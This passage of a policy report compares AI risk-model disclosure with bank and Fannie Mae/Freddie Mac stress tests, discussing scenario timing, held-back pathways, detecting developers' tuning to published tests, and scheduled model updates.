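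The remedy was to move the balance-sheet date from 31 December to 30 September, which the Fed had used before, and to publish proposed scenarios by 15 October. Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* that the economic data are then also fixed before publication. Bao reports that the final rules of September 2026 adjust the test's calendar and largely match the proposal.

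The drawback is that the information is older. When the Fed publishes results at the end of June, the balance sheets will be nine months old instead of six, and a new capital requirement normally takes effect three months later. A frontier developer may have replaced its system by then. But much of the delay comes from the months the Fed allows for comments. An AI regulator could consult once on its rules for writing scenarios, then run each scenario within days of settling which version of the system to test.

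For AI, the developer would deposit a copy of the system with the regulator, including its filters, settings and usage limits, before learning the scenario. This can fail in several ways:

- The developer can still tune to whatever stays the same from one assessment to the next. The Fed admits that its published guides let banks anticipate the main variables.
- The copy may differ from the system that customers use.
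- A developer that finds a real fault after the deposit may put off fixing it if a fix would void the assessment. The regulator should let it fix the fault at once and count the improvement next time.

For trading positions, the Fed went further and proposed choosing a date that had already passed. It would pick any day in the year up to 30 September and announce the choice by 15 October. A bank can't change positions it held months ago, so it can't count on looking safe on the chosen day unless it is safe on most days. If an AI developer kept an archive of every version it offered to customers, a regulator could test a past version in the same way. In the earlier example, a developer blocked 90% of attempts in the month of the assessment and 80% in the other eleven. Testing a month drawn at random would show the 80% figure 11 times out of 12. The weakness of this method is that the developer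 keeps the archive.

### Delaying release, and what can't be undone

A regulator that doesn't want developers to see something before a test can often publish it afterwards, so that outsiders can still check the work. The delay should depend on whether the regulator still uses the material, since a fixed period such as six months doesn't help if next year's questions closely resemble this year's. Banks' losses in successive stress tests were so similar that anyone could predict most of the new results from the old ones.

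Late checking also lets some errors do damage before anyone finds them. If an outsider shows in December that a faulty test made a developer postpone a product in March, correcting the test will not undo the delay. The regulator can limit the harm by letting cleared reviewers see the test in advance and by giving the developer a quick way to challenge its own result.

A regulator can publish later what it withholds now, but it can't take back what it has published. This matters more for some layers of the model than for others. The regulator can replace published test items by writing new ones. It can also re-estimate a parameter, but if the old value was accurate, the new one has to be close to it, so developers will still know roughly what it is. Pathways are the hardest to replace because they describe real ways of doing harm, and an attacker who learns a dangerous method from a published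 pathway can still use it after the regulator revises its model.

This favours releasing material in stages, starting with the layers that reveal least. It also favours trying publication on one pathway first, with real consequences for the score, because European car makers barely exploited their test until lower results saved them money. But a missing pathway may go unnoticed for longer if release is slow, so the regulator should decide at the start what evidence would make it take the next step.

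### Counting the worse of two results

Even when developers know the model well, a regulator can make the test harder to exploit. The Federal Reserve used to apply one market shock each year to banks with large trading operations. In 2025 it asked whether to use more than one, and Bao reports that under the final rules these banks will face two shocks a year, and the larger loss will count. Hedging against one shock will reduce the loss that counts only until the other shock causes the larger loss.

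An AI regulator could do the same with two assumptions about attackers. Suppose the first scenario is the running example, with 100 attempts on pathway A and 50 on B, and the second has 200 on A and 25 on B. Modelled harm is $30 million in both. If the developer raises blocking on B alone from 80% to 90%, modelled harm falls to $20 million in the first scenario but only to $25 million in the second, so the score falls half as much as it would under the first scenario alone. Raising blocking on both pathways to 90% lowers the score to $15 million.

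Neither scenario includes C, so a developer that moves staff from C to A and B still gets its $15 million. Using two scenarios protects against tuning to particular assumptions, but not against a gap they share. Taking the worse result also raises scores. If the two results would be equal without errors, and each has an independent error with a standard deviation of $4 million, the larger will be about $2.3 million too high on average. The regulator would have to allow for this when setting the threshold.

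### Random draws and held-back tests

Once the regulator knows about C, it can put all three pathways on a public list and draw two at random for each assessment, after the developer has fixed its system. It multiplies the harm on the two by 1.5 to estimate the total for all three. The results for the two developers in the earlier comparison, in millions of dollars a year, would be:

| Pathways drawn | Developer that moved staff away from C | Developer with better safeguards everywhere |
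|---|---|---|
| A and B | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| A and C | 55.5 | 19.5 |
| B and C | 63.0 | 27.0 |
| Average, equal to real harm | 47.0 | 23.0 |

With a threshold of $28 million, the developer with better safeguards always passes. The other passes one time in three, so it has about a 4% chance of passing three assessments in a row. The draw saves the regulator the cost of testing one pathway, and its scores are correct on average, although any single score can be far from correct.

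Random drawing works less well when the regulator can test only a small part of a long list, because a developer may then accept the risk of being caught. It can also be unfair if developers face different draws. Using the same draw for everybody solves this, but the regulator then has to test all of them at about the same time, before the first one tells the others what was drawn.

With a held-back test, the developer doesn't know that the pathway is on any list. The regulator publishes A and B, says that it will also test others, and tries 100 requests on C. Suppose it asks for an explanation if the system blocks fewer than 70. A system that blocks 60% of such requests on average would avoid having to explain about 3% of the time, while one that blocks 80% would be asked to explain less than 1% of the time. So a fairly small test can distinguish a developer that has cut its safeguards on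 C from one that hasn't.

Such a test is hard to keep secret. A developer that runs the system on its own computers can read the regulator's requests in its logs, so the regulator needs either its own copy of the system or a reliable way to hide which requests are tests. A developer also can't dispute a pathway it has never seen, so the regulator should use the result to ask questions, show the developer the evidence, and move the pathway to the public list soon afterwards. Secrecy also doesn't help the regulator test for pathways it hasn't thought of, such as C in the original example.

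### Several models, and secret parameters

Another option is to publish one model and keep a second, built by a different team, private as a check. The regulator could then investigate where the two scores differ widely. With three models, it could use the middle score, so a developer would have to tune to at least two of them to benefit. But teams that consult the same experts and use the same incident records will probably make the same mistakes. A private model also gets no public criticism, and when its score differs from the public model's, the regulator has no general reason to assume the private one is right.

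For some models, publishing the method while keeping the parameters secret would be a reasonable compromise. Outsiders could check the structure and run the equations with their own numbers. But as earlier examples showed, a developer can often calculate a missing parameter from its own result or learn it from a series of scores. The regulator can slow this down by limiting how often developers may submit a system and by reporting scores in steps. If it rounded modelled harm to the nearest $10 million, a developer at $30 million would have to raise blocking on A by more than ten points before its score changed.

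The more serious problem for AI is that keeping the parameters secret hides the weakest part of the model. Multiplying four numbers is not controversial, but the experts' estimate that 5% of unblocked attempts will succeed may be badly wrong. A regulator that needs to keep parameters secret could publish the range of the experts' estimates and their reasons, and withhold only the exact value it uses. Critics could then challenge the range, and a developer would still not know exactly how the regulator will score it.

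### A plan for the running example

The plan below assumes that the score only prompts questions and that a reviewer has told the regulator about pathway C. If a score above $15 million automatically delayed a release, the regulator would have to publish more of the parameters and data before using them. It could not safely base a delay on a test the developer had no chance to dispute. If developers already knew the model well, the regulator would lose less by publishing earlier. A regulator modelling biological attacks would withhold more.

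| Layer | Audience, and why | Timing, and why | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathways | The public sees the general types, so that outsiders can spot gaps. Developers and reviewers see the details they need to protect systems. | A and B at once, because developers could soon infer them. C after 90 days, so that developers can protect against it first. | Developers will take staff off anything that isn't on the list. |
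| Equations | Everyone, because anyone can then check the arithmetic. | Before the first assessment, so that errors don't affect a score. | They show developers which inputs are most worth disputing. |
| Parameters | The public sees attempts and damage, which help attackers little. Reviewers see the chance of success at each step, which could help attackers more. | Before the first assessment, because the evidence behind them is weak. | The public can't check the success rates, which may be the least certain numbers in the model. |
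| Data and expert judgements | The public sees averages, ranges and reasons. Reviewers see the raw records, which contain victims' and companies' secrets. | Together with the parameters, because nobody can judge a number without its evidence. | Averages can conceal a poor choice of experts. |
| Scenarios | Everyone, because the assumptions about attackers affect every developer's score. | The rules for writing them in advance, so that people can comment. The exact scenario after developers deposit their systems, so that they can't prepare for it. | Comments on a particular scenario come too late to change the test. |
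| Test items | Reviewers, who can find faulty marking. Later the public, except for items that would help attackers. | To reviewers before use, so that they catch errors in time. To the public once the regulator retires them, when they no longer help with tuning. | The few qualified reviewers may have ties to developers. |
| Thresholds | Everyone, because developers can't plan without them and the public can't judge whether they are lenient. | Well before the assessment, because safeguards take time to build. | A developer may stop improving as soon as it is below $15 million. |
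| Results | The public sees the total, so that it can compare developers. The developer also sees its harm on each pathway, so that it can fix the worst. | The total when the assessment ends, while the system is still in use. The breakdown becomes public after the developer has fixed the weaknesses, so that attackers can't use it. | A series of results lets a developer work out what the regulator has kept secret. |

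## Detecting tuning and keeping the model up to date

A regulator that follows a plan like this will show developers much of its model. It then needs ways to detect tuning and to update the model when it goes out of date. Barr's warning about models that stop changing refers to the US stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy or guarantee a large share of American mortgages.

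### A public test that failed

In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and told it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. The law required OFHEO to seek public comment on the test and to ensure that anyone with the right data could run it. OFHEO published every scenario, equation and parameter in the Federal Register. The work took almost a decade, and the test applied from 2002 to 2008. It required the companies to hold enough capital to survive ten years of extreme interest rates and heavy mortgage losses, plus another 30% of that amount to cover management failures.

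Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters. In 2002 three economists, including Joseph Stiglitz, wrote in a paper for Fannie Mae that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. In September 2008 the government took control of both companies because they were insolvent, and the Treasury later gave them $187.5 billion.

*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) examines how the test treated 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO's model predicted how many borrowers would default from variables such as the loan's age, its size relative to the house price, and the chance that the house was worth less than the debt. OFHEO estimated the model's parameters from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated them.

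To measure the effect, Frame and colleagues used the published model to forecast defaults from 2000 onwards. They gave it the house prices and interest rates that actually followed, so a failure to foresee the crash could not explain its errors. At the end of 2007, the actual two-year default rate was about 2%, but the model predicted about 0.5%.

They then re-estimated the same equations every quarter, using the latest seven years of data from a commercial set of loan records. This roughly halved the errors after 2006. The parameters for borrowers with small deposits had changed most. In data from before 2000, a loan for more than 90% of the house price was about four times as likely to default as one for less than 60%. By the end of 2008, it was 16 times as likely.

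A third version added credit scores, proof of income, local unemployment and county house prices. Frame and colleagues ran all three versions through OFHEO's stress scenario and compared the losses with the 0.45% of capital that the law already required for guaranteed mortgages:

| Mortgage model | Estimated loss when the government took over | When the loss first exceeded 0.45% |
|---|---|---|
| As published, never re-estimated | 0.51% | Third quarter of 2008 |
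| Re-estimated every quarter | 1.7% | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with extra variables | 3.7% | Near the end of 2007 |

The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO assumed that house prices would rise by 2% over the first ten quarters and then fall by 11% from peak to trough. The actual drop was about 18%. With the actual path of prices, the third version showed a loss of 0.67% in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the takeover. Frame and colleagues criticise the assumed early rise, because mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years, but they don't blame OFHEO for failing to predict the worst housing crash on record.

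### Neglect or gaming?

Frame and colleagues attribute the failure to old parameters, missing variables and the mild scenario. They add that full disclosure would have let the companies take risks that the model captured badly, but they don't test whether the companies did so.

Their results give some reason to think that gaming played a small part, at least in these mortgages. A company exploiting the model would have bought loans that looked safe on the published variables but were risky in other ways. Yet new borrowers' credit scores, which the model left out, fell only slightly, with the tenth percentile going from 650 in 1999 to 625 in 2007. Adding credit scores and proof of income to the model barely improved its forecasts, while adding local unemployment and house prices, which the companies did not control, improved them most.

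The companies also had little to gain from lowering their modelled risk. From 2003 to 2007, Freddie Mac's capital requirement under the stress test stayed below 2% of its assets, while a simpler legal minimum required between 3% and 4.5%. Because the higher requirement applied, a better stress test result would not have reduced the capital it had to hold.

This evidence doesn't rule out gaming. Defaults may have risen among borrowers with small deposits because those borrowers had become riskier, or because the companies were buying the worst loans in that category. Companies may also have had more opportunity for gaming with other kinds of mortgage. But neglect explains much of the failure that Frame and colleagues could measure, and nobody has measured how much gaming added.

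Publication probably contributed to the neglect, because OFHEO would have had to take any material change through a cumbersome public procedure, though it still managed to issue technical amendments in December 2006. Politics contributed too. OFHEO depended on Congress for its yearly budget, and the companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, the agency's initial 2005 budget authorisation required its director to be replaced before it received the money. An agency this weak might have failed to update a secret model too.

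### Testing listed and held-back pathways

Neglect and tuning can both make a risk estimate too low, so a regulator needs ways to distinguish them. One way is to compare a developer's safeguards on the published pathways with its safeguards on pathways the regulator has withheld, both before and after publication.

Suppose the safeguards block 80% of attempts in both groups before publication. Afterwards, testers make 200 attempts on each group, and the safeguards block 90% on the listed pathways and 60% on the held-back ones. The gap is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of

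√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.041

The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side, or about 22 to 38 points, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

The warning sign of tuning is the 20-point fall in blocking on the held-back pathways. If testers also made 200 attempts on that group before publication, the interval for the fall is about 11 to 29 points. A gap between the two groups doesn't show tuning by itself, because a safer system can have one too. For example, if blocking had risen to 90% on the listed pathways and stayed at 80% on the others, the system would be safer and the gap would be 10 points.

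These intervals are correct only if the attempts are independent. But the 200 attempts might be 50 on each of four pathways, and a safeguard that fails once on a pathway is likely to fail there again. Even a correlation of 0.05 between attempts on the same pathway widens the interval for the gap to about 15 to 45 points. Adding held-back pathways would therefore narrow the interval more than adding attempts on the same four.

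Several things besides tuning could explain the fall:

- The new test requests may be harder than the old ones, or attackers may have found a technique that works mainly on the held-back pathways.
- The developer may have released a more capable system that is harder to restrain.
- The developer may have loosened a filter that was blocking too many legitimate users.
- The regulator may have listed the most dangerous pathways, which a careful developer would protect first even if nobody were scoring it.

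To check the first explanation, the regulator can run the same new requests on the current system and a copy of the old one. If the old version still blocks 80% on the held-back pathways, the system has changed. If it blocks only 60%, the requests have become harder. To tell the other explanations apart, the regulator has to ask the developer what it changed and why, and compare the answer with records from the time.

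Small changes take many attempts to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60%, the regulator needs about 80 attempts before publication and 80 after. For a fall from 80% to 75%, it needs about 1,100 before and 1,100 after. Each attempt on a held-back pathway may also reveal that pathway.

### Estimates just below the threshold

*Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses* (Burgstahler and Dichev, 1997) found that surprisingly few US companies report small losses and surprisingly many report small profits. The likely reason is that managers who expect a small loss find a way to avoid reporting one. An AI regulator could look for a similar pattern around its $15 million threshold.

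If the $15 million threshold had no effect on the estimates, about as many should fall between $14 million and $15 million as between $15 million and $16 million. The probability that at least 11 of 12 estimates in that range would then fall below the threshold by chance is about 0.3%. With only five estimates, the probability that all of them would fall below it is about 3%. With so few frontier developers, the regulator would probably have to combine several years of estimates.

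Even strong clustering shows only that developers respond to the threshold. In the running example, the developer that moved staff away from pathway C and the one that improved its safeguards everywhere both scored exactly $15 million. Any company may stop working once it reaches its target. A developer that knows about the check for clustering can also avoid it by aiming for $13 million.

Clustering is therefore most useful for deciding which developers' measurements the regulator should repeat. If a developer got under the threshold by submitting the best of several tests, a new test by the regulator would usually give a worse result, whereas a real improvement would appear in the new test too.

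### Comparing predictions with what happened

The most convincing check compares estimates with real outcomes. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) did this for German banks in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. New rules let banks use their own risk models to calculate capital requirements, and banks moved their loans to this approach in stages. For the loans they had moved, the banks' estimates were systematically lower than actual default rates. An earlier version of the paper put the shortfall at 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

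The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk and probably underreported it deliberately rather than by mistake. An AI regulator could look for similar contradictions, such as an internal forecast or insurance application that gives a higher risk estimate than the one the developer submitted.

AI incidents would be much rarer than loan defaults. After the developer in the running example moves its staff, the model predicts an average of one successful attack a year, half from pathway A and half from B. The true average is 2.6, because C adds 1.6. Suppose the regulator investigates only if, according to the model, there was less than a 5% chance of at least as many successful attacks as occurred. After one year, it would take four attacks to trigger an investigation, and the chance of at least that many is only 26%. After three years,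 it would take seven, and the chance is 66%. By then, the developer may have replaced the system several times.

Attempts that get past the safeguards are more common than successful attacks. The model predicts 15 such attempts a year, but the true average is 31, about four standard deviations above the prediction. One year of data would usually show that the prediction is too low. However, these attempts are hard to count because the safeguards missed them. Most would be found only through later searches of the developer's logs or reports from victims and police.

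The regulator can learn more from the cause of an incident than from the number of incidents. One confirmed attack through pathway C shows that the model's list of pathways is incomplete, even if the total number of incidents closely matches the model's prediction.

When predictions are too low, the regulator can first re-estimate its model with recent data, as Frame and colleagues did. If the new version predicts well, old parameters were probably the main problem, though tuning may have caused a parameter to change. If the remaining errors are mainly in figures that developers supply, or on pathways they stopped protecting, tuning is a more likely explanation.

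### Where safeguard spending goes

A regulator can also examine whether a developer's spending follows the published list. Suppose a developer has ten people working on safeguards for each of pathways A, B and C, and after publication it has 14 on A, 15 on B and one on C. The regulator should ask why, but the shift isn't proof of tuning, because one purpose of publishing a risk model is to direct work towards the largest risks.

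The developer's own ranking of risks makes the evidence stronger. If its security team had rated C above A a month before the move, the published list explains the move better than the danger does. If the team had never considered C important, the move may have been an honest mistake.

Spending records are easy to misread. A general safeguard protects several pathways, so any division of its cost between them is partly arbitrary, and a developer that expects an inspection can relabel its teams. The records are most useful alongside test results. If staff left pathway C in March and blocking on C fell in April, while the old version of the system still blocks the same requests, the regulator has fairly strong evidence of tuning.

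### Updating the numbers on a schedule

All these checks compare a developer with the regulator's model, so they become less reliable as the model ages. The easiest way to prevent this is to re-estimate the parameters on fixed dates.

The Federal Reserve's 2025 proposal, which the final rules largely follow, allows models to be re-estimated with new data without consultation. It defines a "model change" as a new model or a conceptual change to an existing one, so adding another year of data doesn't count, even if the coefficients change. Under these rules, OFHEO could have made the update that halved its later forecasting errors without asking for comments.

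This approach works less well for AI, because many of the parameters come from expert judgement. A regulator that picks new experts and gets a lower risk estimate has changed whose judgement the model uses, as well as adding data. The regulator could consult once on how it chooses experts, what it asks them and how it combines their answers. It could then question experts this way every six months and publish the new numbers without another consultation.

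### Deciding which changes need comments

Conceptual changes need more scrutiny, but small ones may not justify a full consultation. The Federal Reserve proposed to seek comments on any change that could move a single bank's capital ratio in the test by at least 0.2 percentage points, or all the banks' ratios by an average of at least 0.1 points in either direction. For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, 0.2 points is $1 billion of capital. The agency would publish smaller changes by 15 May each year and use them immediately. It expected the 0.2-point threshold to exclude routine changes, such as replacing a discontinued interest-rate benchmark.

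The agency would measure each change separately. Two changes that each lowered a bank's projected losses by 0.15 points could therefore take effect without comments, though together they would lower them by 0.3 points. If the agency instead added changes together and let increases offset reductions, a large change in each direction could take effect without comments. An AI regulator could avoid both problems by testing each change separately and also keeping separate yearly totals for increases and reductions.

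A threshold like this delays the most important corrections. Adding pathway C to the running example raises the original developer's modelled harm by $16 million, so it would be material under any sensible definition, while correcting a small error in the damage figure for A might not be.

### Emergency changes

During the COVID-19 pandemic, hotels were emptier than any in the Federal Reserve's data, so its model of commercial property loans gave unreasonable results. The agency adjusted the model while the test was under way. Under the 2025 proposal, it could still make small adjustments like this, but it would have to seek comments before making a material one.

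An AI regulator could instead make an urgent change first and consult afterwards. US law already allows agencies to skip advance notice when they have "good cause", though courts interpret this narrowly. The regulator could publish its reason and invite comments on the day the change takes effect. The change would then lapse after six months unless the regulator had answered the comments. If the details would help attackers, the regulator could publish only the general type of threat at first.

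Developers would reasonably fear that a regulator could call any change urgent. To guard against this, the regulator could use an emergency change only to prompt questions until the consultation ends.

### Version records and expiry dates

Developers and outsiders need to know which version of the model produced each score. The Federal Reserve's *Proposed Model Changes for 2026 Stress Test* (2025) summarises and gives the reason for each proposed change from the previous year's models. The agency also keeps the proposed and final versions of its scenario data side by side on its website.

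A regulator can use old versions of its model to separate the effects of revising the model from the effects of changes in a developer's system. Suppose a developer's score falls from $30 million to $18 million in a year when the regulator also revised its model. The regulator runs the new system through the old model and gets $24 million. Changes in the system therefore account for $6 million of the fall, and the revision for the other $6 million. Adding up the effects of revisions over several years would also show whether comments were steadily making the model more lenient, as Barr predicts for the stress test.

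An expiry date stops a regulator from leaving a parameter unchanged indefinitely. If OFHEO's parameters had expired every two years from 2002, the agency would have had to re-estimate them in 2004 and 2006. Frame and colleagues found that the re-estimated model already showed a substantial rise in expected defaults from 2005.

If the regulator has to stop using the model on the expiry date, developers gain from delaying its replacement. If an expired parameter instead switches to a more cautious value, developers have a reason to supply new evidence quickly, but the regulator may be tempted to let parameters expire. As a compromise, the regulator could keep using the old value for three months, with a public warning, and then switch to the cautious one.

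Some parameters should expire when a specified event occurs, whatever the date. For example, the regulator could require a new estimate for a parameter based on a hacking test as soon as any system solves 90% of the test's tasks.

### How much consultation slows a model down

The Federal Reserve took about 11 months, including an extended comment period, to go from releasing its models to adopting the final rules. The consultation covered 21 models and new procedures for changing them, so a single revision should be quicker, but the agency has not yet completed one under the new rules.

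The clearest drawback of consultation so far is the decision to hold banks' buffers unchanged until 2027, which Barr opposed. Under the freeze, banks kept their old buffers whether they had become riskier or safer since the previous test.

But the freeze probably did not lower the total requirement. Campbell reports an unusually small fall in capital in the 2026 test, so new buffers would probably have been lower on average. The main drawback was that the requirements no longer matched the differences between banks. If the 2026 test was too mild, as Barr believes, new buffers based on it would have been too low.

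The freeze also happened because the test already set binding requirements when its rules changed. An AI regulator that consulted on its model before making scores binding would have no old requirements to freeze, but a large revision later could cause the same problem.

In February 2026, banks' trade associations asked the Federal Reserve to seek comments on every model change, according to a statement on Mondo Visione. This would give banks more certainty, but it would also make Barr's prediction more likely to come true, because small corrections would have to wait for the same procedure as large ones.

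The evidence supports a limited version of the freezing objection. Consultation can delay conceptual changes and the requirements based on them by many months, but it need not delay new data. OFHEO's failure to use new data had political as well as procedural causes.

### When systems change faster than the model

Delays do more harm when what a model measures changes quickly. If a developer releases a new system every three months, it will release at least three during an 11-month consultation. In the running example, suppose the developer that moved its staff won't protect pathway C until the regulator adds it to the model. Harm on C is then $32 million a year instead of $8 million, so an 11-month wait adds about $22 million in harm.

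The test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had a similar weakness. It covered only mortgages that the companies already held or guaranteed, and assumed that they would take on no new ones for ten years. An estimate made in 2005 therefore could not include mortgages from 2006 and 2007, which made up more than half of those that defaulted in 2008. When the government took over the companies, Frame and colleagues' best model gave expected losses of about 5.6% on loans from those two years, compared with 1.4% on loans from 2004.

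OFHEO left new loans out of the test. *OFHEO's Risk-Based Capital Stress Test* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, advised against including them because OFHEO would have had to guess how managers would behave in a crisis. Those guesses could have determined the whole capital requirement, and would have made the test harder for outsiders to reproduce. GAO suggested that supervisors watch new business directly instead.

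An AI regulator would have even less basis for predicting what a developer's next system will be able to do. It could require a new estimate before each release and treat each estimate as valid only for the version assessed. It could also watch for changes between releases, since a developer can give an existing system new tools or loosen its filters without calling it a new product.

A regulator that wants both speed and consultation could run two versions of its model. It would use the newest version, with new pathways and data, to decide what to ask developers, and the most recent version to have completed a consultation for anything binding. If the two versions' scores for the same system differed by more than $5 million, the regulator would have to publish the difference and start a consultation within a month.
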